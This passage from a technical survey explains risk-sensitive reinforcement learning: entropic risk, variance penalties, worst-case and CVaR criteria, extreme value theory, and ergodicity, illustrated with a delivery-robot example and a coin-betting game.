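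Learning this step-by-step objective can also require far more data, partly because rare bad outcomes have so much influence on the score. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). With β = 1, this exponential is about 22,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and exceeds 10⁴³ when γ is 0.99.

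### When the exponentials become too small

The multiplicative equation is mathematically exact, but computers can only store numbers within a limited range. At β = 0.05, one safe trip multiplies Z by exp(−4), or about 0.018. After 26 trips, the product is too small for the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, so the computer rounds it to zero and the agent can't tell one policy from another.

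Working with logarithms throughout would avoid this, but it creates a bias when the agent learns from samples, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) aims to keep the unbiased exponential equation without computing its huge or tiny values directly. In an actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. Here, the critic outputs the logarithm of Z. The training update still contains a difference of exponentials, so the method factors out the larger one, which leaves a remainder between −1 and 1. It then rescales the factor across each batch of data and clips extreme values.

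They tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, with two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. The stabilised critic led to an optimal policy in all four settings, while a critic that learned Z directly did so in only one. In the risk-averse settings, the direct critic's estimates and gradients had shrunk almost to zero.

Granados and Pacheco then used three simulated robots: a swimmer, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant". They added random noise to the reward in one region of each track and let the robots earn reward by moving in either direction. Robots trained with their method mostly stayed out of the noisy regions, and the method beat an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three robots. Compared with a method that penalises per-step variance, it did better on the ant and about as well on the other two. The noise averaged zero, and a robot could avoid it by going the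 other way, so these tests show little about how the method behaves when steadier returns require giving up a lot of reward. The researchers acknowledge that their fixes may not work in every setting and that β still needs tuning for each task.

### Changing the reward or the learning rule

A simpler approach is to change how the agent learns from its errors. Many algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, r + γv(s′) − v(s), which is positive when a step turns out better than the agent estimated and negative when it turns out worse. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed multiplying positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, with κ (kappa) between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives negative errors more weight, so the learned value settles below the mean. Szlak and Shamir (2021) explain in *Replay For Safety* that the method can move gradually from maximising the expected return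 to maximising the worst case.

If each delivery counts as one step, κ = 0.5 gives values of 71 for the drawbridge, about 87 for the crowd and 80 for the safe route. The crowd's value falls below the safe route's only when κ exceeds about 0.85. Near κ = 1, the values approach the worst outcomes, 62 for the drawbridge and 0 for the crowd.

Szlak and Shamir get a similar effect without changing the learning rule. Like many agents, theirs stores past experiences and learns from them again, but it repeats experiences of actions with highly variable rewards more often, and it chooses the worst of these. This lets the agent be cautious about particular actions instead of applying the same κ everywhere.

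Another option is to penalise reward volatility, the variance of the reward at individual steps. An algorithm can hold the average reward per step fixed at r̄, subtract λ(r − r̄)² from each reward, train in the ordinary way, and then update r̄. Panda and colleagues credit Bisi and colleagues with a version of this measure that has a Bellman-like recursion. They describe this version as sacrificing generality to make the problem tractable.

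Volatility, the variance of the per-step rewards, can differ greatly from the variance of the return. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 1 at each of 100 steps. If a fresh coin toss decides each reward, the return has a variance of 25. If a single toss decides all 100 rewards, the variance is 2,500. The volatility is 0.25 in both cases. Volatility can also be high when the return never varies. The safe delivery route always returns 80, but its volatility is 475 because it gives 19 rewards of −1 and then a final reward of 99.

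Low enough volatility still keeps the return steady, because the variance of the return over 100 steps can never exceed 100² times the per-step variance. But the agent may reject policies whose ups and downs would have cancelled out.

### Should good surprises count against a policy?

Szlak and Shamir object that a variance penalty penalizes unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. Suppose one safe trip in a hundred earns a 1,000-point tip. The mean rises from 80 to 90, but the variance rises from 0 to 9,900. With λ = 0.025, the score falls from 80 to about −158, so the agent would prefer the safe route without the chance of a tip, even though that chance could never leave the robot worse off.

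Entropic risk avoids this problem. Mortensen and Talebi note that if one policy's return is always at least as high as another's, its entropic score is also at least as high. At β = 0.05, the route with the tip scores 80.2. The agent gives the possible windfall almost no value but doesn't penalize it.

The objection is weaker when consistency is itself a goal. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that deposits material on a surface. The engineer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the finished components to be alike. An unusually thick layer makes a component different just as a thin one does, so the two-sided penalty matches what the engineer wants.

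Panda and colleagues make the same argument about superconducting wire. The wire should have a high critical current, which is the most it can carry without resistance, but if that value varies along the wire, less of the wire meets specification. Earlier methods that penalise variance often train a second critic to estimate it. Panda and colleagues instead use either the spread of the agent's own action values during training or the disagreement among ten copies that each learn from a random half of the data. They limit the penalty and prove that learning converges even if the variance estimate is wrong.

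That guarantee does not generally ensure that the agent converges to the policy that a penalty on the true variance would produce. The agent's penalty instead measures instability in what it has learned, which can come from too little data as well as from chance in the environment.

The first test was a 12-by-12 grid with a patch of squares whose rewards were noisy but no worse on average. With the spread-based estimate and a suitable penalty, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to 500, while the mean stayed at roughly 35 to 40. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40 to 50 per cent.

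For the wire, Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 measurements from a real production line and trained the agent on that model to adjust a heater's current and voltage. The table gives results for the spread-based method, averaged over 10 training runs with 40 test episodes each.

| Penalty weight | Mean critical current (A) | Standard deviation late in the episode (A) | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean return of worst 10% |
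|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The researchers emphasise a weight of 0.01, which cut the late variation in critical current by 74 per cent but lowered its mean by 6.3 per cent. A weight of 0.1 looks better on most of their measures, with a higher mean current, less variation and the same spread of returns.

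The size of the improvement depends heavily on the simulation. The researchers chose the noise themselves and made it larger near the heater's limits and after abrupt adjustments, both of which a cautious agent can learn to avoid. When they increased the scale of the agent's adjustments by a third, the best reduction in the standard deviation of the return fell from 63 per cent to 13 per cent. They did not test the policy on the production line.

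Returns in the worst tenth of episodes were highest with a weight of 1, at 53.43, even though returns overall varied more than with a weight of 0.01 or 0.1. The higher mean return outweighed the extra spread. A manufacturer who needs uniform wire would choose 0.1, but one who mainly fears a bad production run would do better with 1.

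## How can an agent be made to avoid rare, very large losses?

An operator who mainly fears bad runs can score a policy by its worst possible return or by the average of the worst few per cent of its returns. Both scores depend on rare events, so an agent may need a very large number of runs to estimate them.

### Preparing for the worst possible outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by its worst possible return. In his example, an agent that follows this criterion picks the policy whose average return is 1 point lower than the other's, because its worst return is 266 points higher.

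Heger also adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result, so good and bad results average out. Heger's version keeps the lowest result so far:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′. The estimates have to start high because they can only fall, so one bad result lowers an estimate permanently.

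Suppose the can robot chooses only between searching and recharging. In the worst case, every search on a high battery leaves it low and every search on a low battery leaves it flat. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore recharges when the battery is low. Under this policy, a high battery is worth about 10.5 in the worst case and 16.9 on average. The robot would make the same choice even if the chance of a flat battery were one in a million.

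Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge with random movement. García and Fernández report that he found it extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good. His alternative mixed the value of the best next action with that of the worst. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, but its agent sometimes reached the goal, while Heger's never did. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case approach "typically too restrictive".

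The worst case can also be taken over models of the environment instead of outcomes. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its expected return under the least favourable ones. If the operator knows only that a search on a low battery fails between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, the can robot plans for 20 per cent and recharges. If the range is 5 to 12 per cent, it searches, because recharging is better only above about 14 per cent. Since the agent still judges each model by its average return, this method protects it against uncertainty about the probabilities but not against rare bad outcomes.

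### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Heger later proposed a milder criterion that ignores the worst returns if their total probability is below some α. This amounts to scoring a policy by a quantile of its return, called the value at risk (VaR), which does not depend on how bad the returns below it are.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on them, because it is the average return over the worst share α of runs. The worst tenth of crowd trips consists of the 1 per cent in which someone destroys the robot and another 9 per cent that return 90, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.9 × 90 = 81.

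| Route | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drawbridge | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Crowd | 90 | 81 | 72 | 0 |

Whether the robot avoids the crowd depends on α. At α = 0.1 the crowd scores higher than the safe route, and it scores lower only when α is less than 0.09. VaR is even less sensitive, since the crowd scores 90 at every α above 0.01. With a smaller α, the robot can still prefer the crowd if the loss is rare enough. If someone destroyed the robot on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the crowd would score 81 at α = 0.01, again higher than the safe route.

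To calculate CVaR from its definition, an algorithm first has to find the worst runs, and these change whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, state it for returns as

CVaR(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − G, 0)] }

Here η (eta) is a target, and the formula subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below it. For the crowd at α = 0.1, a target of 90 gives 90 − 10 × 0.9 = 81, while 80 gives 72 and 95 gives 36. The VaR is the target that gives the highest value, but it doesn't have to be known in advance. Once η is fixed, the formula requires only an ordinary average.

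### Learning from the worst runs

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives a policy gradient for CVaR. The algorithm runs the policy N times, sorts the returns and takes the one at position αN as its estimate v of the VaR. It then averages (G − v)z over the runs with returns no higher than v, where z is again the direction that makes a run's actions more likely. Because G − v is never positive in these runs, each update makes their actions less likely.

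An ordinary policy gradient algorithm can subtract any constant from the return without changing the gradient on average. For CVaR, the constant has to be the VaR, because the boundary of the tail moves as the policy changes. Tamar and colleagues show that without this correction, the error in the gradient can be arbitrarily large. Their estimate of the VaR is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, and they prove that the method converges to a local optimum. They used it to train a risk-sensitive Tetris player.

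With α = 0.1, nine in ten of the method's runs have no direct effect on the update, even if they show how to earn much more. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a term from earlier work, "blindness to success", for CVaR's neglect of good outcomes. A batch can also contain none of the rare losses. In about 37 per cent of batches of 100 crowd trips, every robot survives. All the returns are then 90, so the estimated gradient is zero.

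Tamar and colleagues got significantly better results with importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution and reweights them to correct for the change. The agent learns more about the tail if the new distribution contains more bad runs. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), which puts a limit on CVaR, also uses importance sampling. The method works best when the designer already knows what makes bad runs more likely.

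### Planning with a running target

An agent that plans backwards from state to state has a different problem. As with variance, it has to keep track of the reward it has collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011, Muni and colleagues explain, that one extra number is enough. Let y be the amount the agent still needs to reach the target η. After a reward r, the new amount is

y′ = (y − r)/γ

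Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later rewards. For each pair of state and y, the algorithm finds the action that leads to the smallest expected shortfall. It then chooses the starting target that gives the highest CVaR.

Suppose the target is 160 points over two undiscounted trips, the shortcut is unavailable and the robot takes the drawbridge first. If it earns 98, it avoids the crowd on the second trip, because only the safe route and the drawbridge guarantee the remaining 62. If it earns 62, it needs 98 more and goes through the crowd, which would leave it 8.9 points short on average, compared with 18 for the safe route. Moghimi and Ku note that a run of good luck makes such an agent more cautious. In this example, bad luck also makes the robot take more risks, which its operator may not expect.

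Bäuerle and Ott's equation puts the whole learning signal at the end of the run, which makes it hard for the agent to work out which actions mattered. Muni and colleagues also show that the equation has a useless solution, a value of zero everywhere, and that this is its only solution among bounded functions. They instead reward each step by the amount it reduces the shortfall:

max(y, 0) − max(y − r, 0)

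With 160 points still needed, a trip that returns 98 earns a reward of 98. A second such trip earns only 62, because points beyond the target don't count. The new equation has only one bounded solution, the correct one, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point. The algorithm has to approximate y on a grid, but one training run produces policies for every α.

### CVaR as an adversary

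CVaR is also the lowest average an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, provided it can't multiply any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of destruction in the crowd from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, which lowers the average to 81. At α = 0.01, it can make destruction certain, so the average is 0. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore plans for a set of altered models, much like the agent in a robust decision process.

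Chow and colleagues used this idea in 2015 to build a planning algorithm in which the remaining tail share changes from step to step. Muni and colleagues report that Hau and colleagues in 2023, and Godbout and Durand in 2025, found that the decomposition does not optimise the intended objective, so the algorithm can miss the best policy.

### Learning the whole distribution

An agent that has learned the full distribution of its return can calculate CVaR directly from that distribution. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) assumes that the return is normally distributed, so its critic learns only the mean and variance. The CVaR is then the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

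In one study, simulated cars learned to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. A collision gave a reward of −50. Earlier trials used much larger penalties, such as −1,000, but these made the cars so cautious that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre. With CVaR, one network learned policies for a range of α values. Lower values led to fewer collisions and longer waits.

The normal distribution fits rare disasters poorly. For the crowd route, it gives a CVaR of about 65 at α = 0.01, but the true value is 0. The published multiplier is also too small because it evaluates the normal curve at α instead of at the α quantile. At α = 0.01, this gives about 0.8 instead of the correct value of about 2.7. If the experiments used that formula, the cars were less cautious than their α implies.

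Quantile regression estimates the distribution of returns without assuming its shape. For each state and action, the agent stores N estimates, each for a different quantile of the return. To learn the 10 per cent quantile, it moves the estimate down by 0.9 of a small step when a sampled return falls below it and up by 0.1 of a step when one falls above it. These movements balance when a tenth of the returns lie below the estimate. In practice, algorithms often shrink the steps smoothly when the sampled return is close to the estimate. The average of the lowest αN estimates approximates the CVaR.

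The number of estimates limits how rare an event the agent can represent. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about 1.6 per cent. The crowd's return at that point is 90, so even perfectly trained quantiles for a single trip do not reflect the possibility of the robot's destruction.

### The worst runs or the worst steps

The CVaR discussed so far, called static CVaR, applies to the return of the whole run. A designer can instead reapply it at each step, as with the entropic score. This nested version again has a Bellman equation, but the adversary gets a new allowance at every step.

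The difference between nested and static CVaR becomes large over many steps. On the drawbridge route at α = 0.5, one trip has a CVaR of 62. Over 100 trips, nested CVaR is 6,200, the total if the bridge is up every time. Static CVaR is about 7,857, the average total over the worst half of all 100-trip runs.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats the static and nested versions as separate modelling choices. The static version may let the agent enter a dangerous state if the run's overall risk is acceptable, whereas the nested version controls risk at every step. The static version can also be time-inconsistent if the agent recalculates CVaR partway through a run.

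Many deep learning systems learn a distribution of returns for each action, then choose the action with the best CVaR in the current state. Moghimi and Ku, as well as Muni and colleagues, cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that this method generally optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

### Giving some weight to good runs

Spectral risk measures reduce CVaR's blindness to success. They take a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return:

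∫ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the return at quantile u. The weights φ(u) add up to 1 and never increase from the worst quantile to the best. For CVaR, φ is 1/α over the worst fraction α of returns and zero elsewhere.

Suppose policy A always returns 80, while policy B returns 80 in a tenth of runs and 95 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 80 at α = 0.1, so an agent that maximizes only CVaR has no reason to prefer B. The average of CVaR and the mean return is 80 for A and 86.75 for B.

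Moghimi and Ku's algorithm optimises these measures by alternating between two steps. It uses the current return distribution to construct a function h that gives bad returns more influence, then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of h(G), where G is the return. For CVaR, h is the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the target held fixed. Moghimi and Ku prove that the algorithm converges on problems with finitely many states and actions when the agent can keep collecting data. They also report better results than earlier risk-sensitive methods, including when the agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

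### Too few bad runs

At α = 0.01, 1,000 runs provide only ten observations of the tail. The true CVaR of the crowd route at this level is 0, but in about 7 per cent of samples of 1,000 trips, five or fewer robots are destroyed and the estimated CVaR is at least 45. An agent that compares many policies may therefore favour those whose estimates are high by luck.

Mortensen and Talebi find that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for nested CVaR grows as 1/α², so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. They also prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for risk measures built on a utility that drops to minus infinity. The worst-case criterion is one of these, because it treats any return below the guaranteed minimum as infinitely bad. An outcome can completely change the worst case yet be so unlikely that it never appears in the sample.

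### Extrapolating from moderately bad runs

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate the probability of larger ones. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold u and records how far each larger loss exceeds it. For many distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

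The scale σ (sigma) describes the size of the excesses. The tail index ξ (xi) describes how slowly the probability of larger losses falls, so a higher ξ makes huge losses more common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential.

The fitted curve gives an estimate of CVaR beyond most of the data. If s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by α, the average loss in the tail is

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

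Suppose 100 of 1,000 losses exceed a threshold of 20, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.25. At α = 0.001, a direct estimate would use only the worst run. The formula uses all 100 excesses and gives an average loss of about 84 in the worst 0.1% of runs. If ξ were 0.45, the estimate would be about 169, so an error of 0.2 in the tail index can double the estimated loss.

Choosing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. The Pareto formula may not fit the excesses over a low threshold, but raising the threshold to make the formula more accurate leaves fewer data.

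When ξ is 1 or more, CVaR, the average loss in the tail, is infinite. Any finite sample still has a finite average, so a program that computes CVaR directly from a sample will return an ordinary-looking figure.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) uses threshold excesses in the critic to model the tail of the return distribution for each state and action. Davar, Godin and Garrido instead used them to estimate the CVaR of a policy's total cost, in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024). Their method outperformed estimates based directly on the sample in several simulations. But it had to change each policy parameter separately to measure the effect on the estimate, which limited it to small policies.

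### A test on financial hedging

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the method to neural networks by calculating the effect of all the parameters at once. Their main test simulates a trader who has sold a call option. The share price starts at 100, and after 63 trading days the trader must pay any amount by which the price exceeds 140. The price occasionally jumps upwards, typically by about 50 per cent. Each day the agent decides how many shares to hold as protection.

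One network was trained on CVaR calculated directly from the sample and another on the extreme-value estimate, with everything else kept the same. Both used a confidence level of 0.999, which is a tail share α of 0.001. Over four training runs each, the extreme-value networks improved faster and more consistently at first, but the two methods reached similar CVaR after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data.

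The trained policies were then compared on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme paths from the 0.1 per cent of cases with the largest option payouts. Positive hedging errors are losses.

| Hedging error | Direct CVaR, ordinary | Extreme value, ordinary | Direct CVaR, extreme | Extreme value, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
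| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme-value policy cut the average loss on extreme paths by 43 per cent and barely changed performance on ordinary ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that overall risk did not fall by as much. Extreme paths make up one path in 1,000, so the improvement lowers the average error across all paths by less than 0.01.

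The advantage appeared with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, which provide between 50 and 400 observations at α = 0.001. More data did not clearly improve either policy, so scarce data may not fully explain the difference.

The results from the two test samples are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group, and under the direct CVaR policy about five of those 100 should produce errors above 49.22. The largest error in the ordinary sample was only 50.09. This could happen by chance, but it is unlikely enough to justify repeating the test independently.

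There is also a weakness in how the method estimates the tail. It calculates ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses:

ξ = ½ × (1 − mean²/variance)

The estimated tail index is always below ½, however heavy the true tail is, so the program's check for values above 0.99 never rejects a threshold. The program also tests whether the Pareto curve fits the excesses, and it returns to the direct estimate if no threshold passes. The researchers note that passing this test does not prove that the tail has that shape.

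### Events missing from the data

Extreme value theory can extrapolate only if larger losses follow the same pattern as those in the sample. The simulator in the hedging test included rare price jumps. If it had left them out, the Pareto curve would have described the tail of ordinary price movements, and simulating more paths would have made that estimate more precise without accounting for the jumps.

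A robot on the crowd route returns either 90 or 0, so there are no moderately bad trips to extrapolate from. If every robot in a sample survives, the operator can't tell from the sample how large a loss would be, and has to know from another source that someone could destroy the robot. The sample does limit how likely the loss can be. After 299 trips without a disaster, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one on a given trip is below about 1 per cent, provided the trips are independent and the conditions stay the same.

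People may fail to supply that knowledge even when the environment is stable. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that some disasters surprise people because they treat an unlikely event as impossible and underestimate its harm. In the paper's mathematical model, more experience brings an agent's estimates closer to the human's mistaken picture of the world but does not close the gap between that picture and reality.

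*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) reports that there is no known general-purpose way to avoid new kinds of failure. It proposes an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under the worst of a set of possible world-models. A single parameter controls how many models the agent considers. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic, but the agent will avoid an action because of the risk of destruction only if at least one model in the set allows for that outcome.

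## Why can a policy with a good average end in ruin?

An agent can choose a policy that ends in ruin even when it knows that someone may destroy it. Its objective may leave out most of the reward it would lose if destroyed. Or its gains and losses may compound, so that very large returns in a few runs keep the average high while the returns in nearly all the others shrink towards zero. A longer horizon brings the missing reward into the objective but doesn't change how gains and losses compound.

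### When destruction ends all later reward

A robot that always goes through the crowd survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ. Half of all such robots are gone by the 69th trip. The robot averages 89.1 points on each trip that it is still there to start, so its expected total over n trips is

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The safe route earns 80n.

| Trips | Chance of surviving the crowd | Expected total, crowd | Expected total, safe |
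|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8,910 | 80,000 |

From the 23rd trip on, the route through the crowd has a lower expected total than the safe route. Its expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, because the robot completes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it. An agent that must commit to one route for 23 trips or more will therefore choose the safe one if it maximizes expected points, even without a measure of risk.

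A robot that can switch routes does even better by taking the safe route until 11 trips remain and then going through the crowd. With 10 trips left after the current one, destruction would forfeit about 852 points of future reward. At a 1 per cent chance of destruction, the expected loss is 8.5 points, less than the 9.1 points gained by going through the crowd on the current trip. With 11 trips left after the current one, the expected loss is 9.3 points, so the safe route is better. Over the final 11 trips, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. This gamble is sensible if the operator is going to scrap the robot afterwards anyway, but not if the model stops there only because the budget year ends.

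The crossover also depends on whether the operator counts trips or time. Baumann and colleagues compare the routes per trip, but a trip through the crowd takes half as long. If each robot sets off again at once, the expected total for the crowd route stays ahead for about 1,900 time steps. By then, about 85 per cent of the robots that use it are gone.

Discounting works like a shorter horizon. With a discount factor γ per trip, the route through the crowd is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and the safe route is worth 80/(1 − γ). The two are equal at γ = 9.1/9.9, or about 0.92, which is why the robot walked into the crowd at 0.9 and avoided it at 0.95. When destruction is rarer, the robot avoids the crowd only if its discount factor is closer to 1. The threshold is about 0.992 if someone in the crowd destroys the robot on one trip in 1,000, and about 0.9992 if it happens on one trip in 10,000. A robot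 with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore accept a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction on every trip.

So expected return does account for ruin if the horizon is long enough and the model includes the reward that ruin would cut off. This assumes that the agent already knows which actions can destroy it. If it has to find out by trying them, it may be destroyed in the process.

### When gains and losses multiply

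*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a coin game introduced by Ole Peters. An agent starts with 100 points and stakes a share f of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake and tails removes 40 per cent of it.

If the agent stakes everything, each toss multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, so its mean wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent that gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10 per cent every two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round. If the agent starts with 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100.

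| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ | about 0.01% |

No single toss ruins the agent, and its wealth never quite reaches zero, so a long enough run of heads could always restore it. But the chance of such a run becomes so small that almost every agent ends up as badly off as if it had lost everything.

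Planning over more rounds doesn't make an agent that maximises expected wealth more cautious. Mean wealth after n rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05f)ⁿ, which rises with the stake f for every n, so the agent stakes everything whether one round remains or 1,000. Discounting doesn't change its choice either, because a larger stake raises the expected reward in every round.

When heads and tails balance, wealth grows each round by a factor of

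√[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)] = √(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

Long-run growth is highest at f = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. At f = 0.5 growth is zero, and above that typical wealth shrinks. Choosing the stake with the highest long-run growth is known as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. With a quarter staked each time, median wealth after 1,000 rounds is about 49,800 points. The policy is still risky in the short run. After 100 rounds, about 31 per cent of agents that follow it have less than they started with, compared with about 4 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

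A learning algorithm can learn to favour reckless stakes even though it trains on a finite number of runs, which might not include the rare large wins that raise the mean. Baumann and colleagues trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, for 100,000 episodes and then ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median final wealth was 0.00025 points and the mean was 115. A few training runs had produced huge winnings, which were enough to make risky stakes look attractive.

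When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare winners. This is probably still a gross underestimate. A constant stake of about 69 per cent would produce the median they found, and the true mean for that stake is above 10¹⁶.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic rewards

A reward process is ergodic if averaging over many agents at one moment gives the same answer as following one agent for ever:

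E[rₜ] = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T → ∞

The equation has to hold for every step t and, with probability 1, for every individual run. When the player stakes everything in the coin game, the left side grows by 5 per cent a round while the right side is zero.

Baumann and colleagues also define asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the two averages to agree only at late time steps. They list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, and the crowd route fails the strict definition because a robot's expected reward on its first trip is 89.1 while its long-run average is zero. The route is still asymptotically ergodic, because the expected reward on trip n is 89.1 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which also falls to zero. One of their theorems covers this case, since a robot that always uses the crowd route ends up in the same absorbing state wherever it starts. This is why a long horizon is enough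 to make the expectation reflect the robot's destruction, but not the coin game's losses.

Ergodicity concerns the average reward per step, not the total. Suppose an agent receives +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step. Its average reward converges to zero in almost every run, so the process is ergodic, as a theorem in the later paper implies. The 2023 paper misleadingly uses this example to illustrate non-ergodic rewards, on the grounds that the variance of their total grows without limit. But an agent's total can drift far from its mean without the problem found in the coin game.

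Rewards can also be non-ergodic without any ruin. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot whose owner sends it to either a small town or a big city, with a different chance of destruction in each. If the robot stays where it is sent, the average reward over both places may not match what it can expect in either, and the policy with the best average may not be the best for the town or the city.

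Including the agent's wealth in the state gives the coin game the Markov property, even though each reward depends on everything the agent has won so far. The rewards are still non-ergodic, because the distribution of wealth never converges.

Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an endless run, works for the delivery robot but fails in the coin game. The robot's long-run average is higher on the safe route, so the method favours that route. In the coin game, the method takes the expectation before letting time go to infinity. The expectation removes the coin's randomness and leaves only the 5 per cent growth in the mean, so the agent again stakes everything.

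### Learning a transformation of the return

An alternative is to keep an ordinary algorithm and change the numbers it receives. An ergodicity transformation is a function h of the accumulated return R, chosen so that the increments

h(Rₜ₊₁) − h(Rₜ)

are ergodic. The agent then receives these increments as its rewards, and maximising their expectation also maximises the long-run growth of a single run.

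For the coin game, h is the logarithm. When the agent stakes everything, heads adds log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to h and tails subtracts about 0.51, whether the agent has 10 points or 10,000. The average change is about −0.05, so an agent rewarded with these changes learns that staking everything loses.

In most environments nobody knows h in advance. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate it from a recorded run, using a standard method for giving a series constant variance:

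h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), for u from 0 to x

Here v(u) measures how large the next change in the return tends to be when the return is u. The researchers plot the logarithm of each squared change against the return before it, fit a smooth curve and calculate h from the curve. In the coin game, the typical change is proportional to the agent's wealth, so 1/√v(u) is proportional to 1/u and the integral is a logarithm, apart from a constant. Constant variance does not guarantee ergodic increments, and they present the method as an approximation.

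They trained PPO again with both transformations and ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With both transformations, the typical outcome was a gain instead of a loss, but the median was still far below the 49,800 from always staking a quarter. The learned transformation did better than the logarithm, but the difference means little because the researchers warn that the figures vary between training runs. The agent sometimes got stuck staking nothing, and this always happened with the risk-averse setting of an exponential transformation of the kind used in entropic risk.

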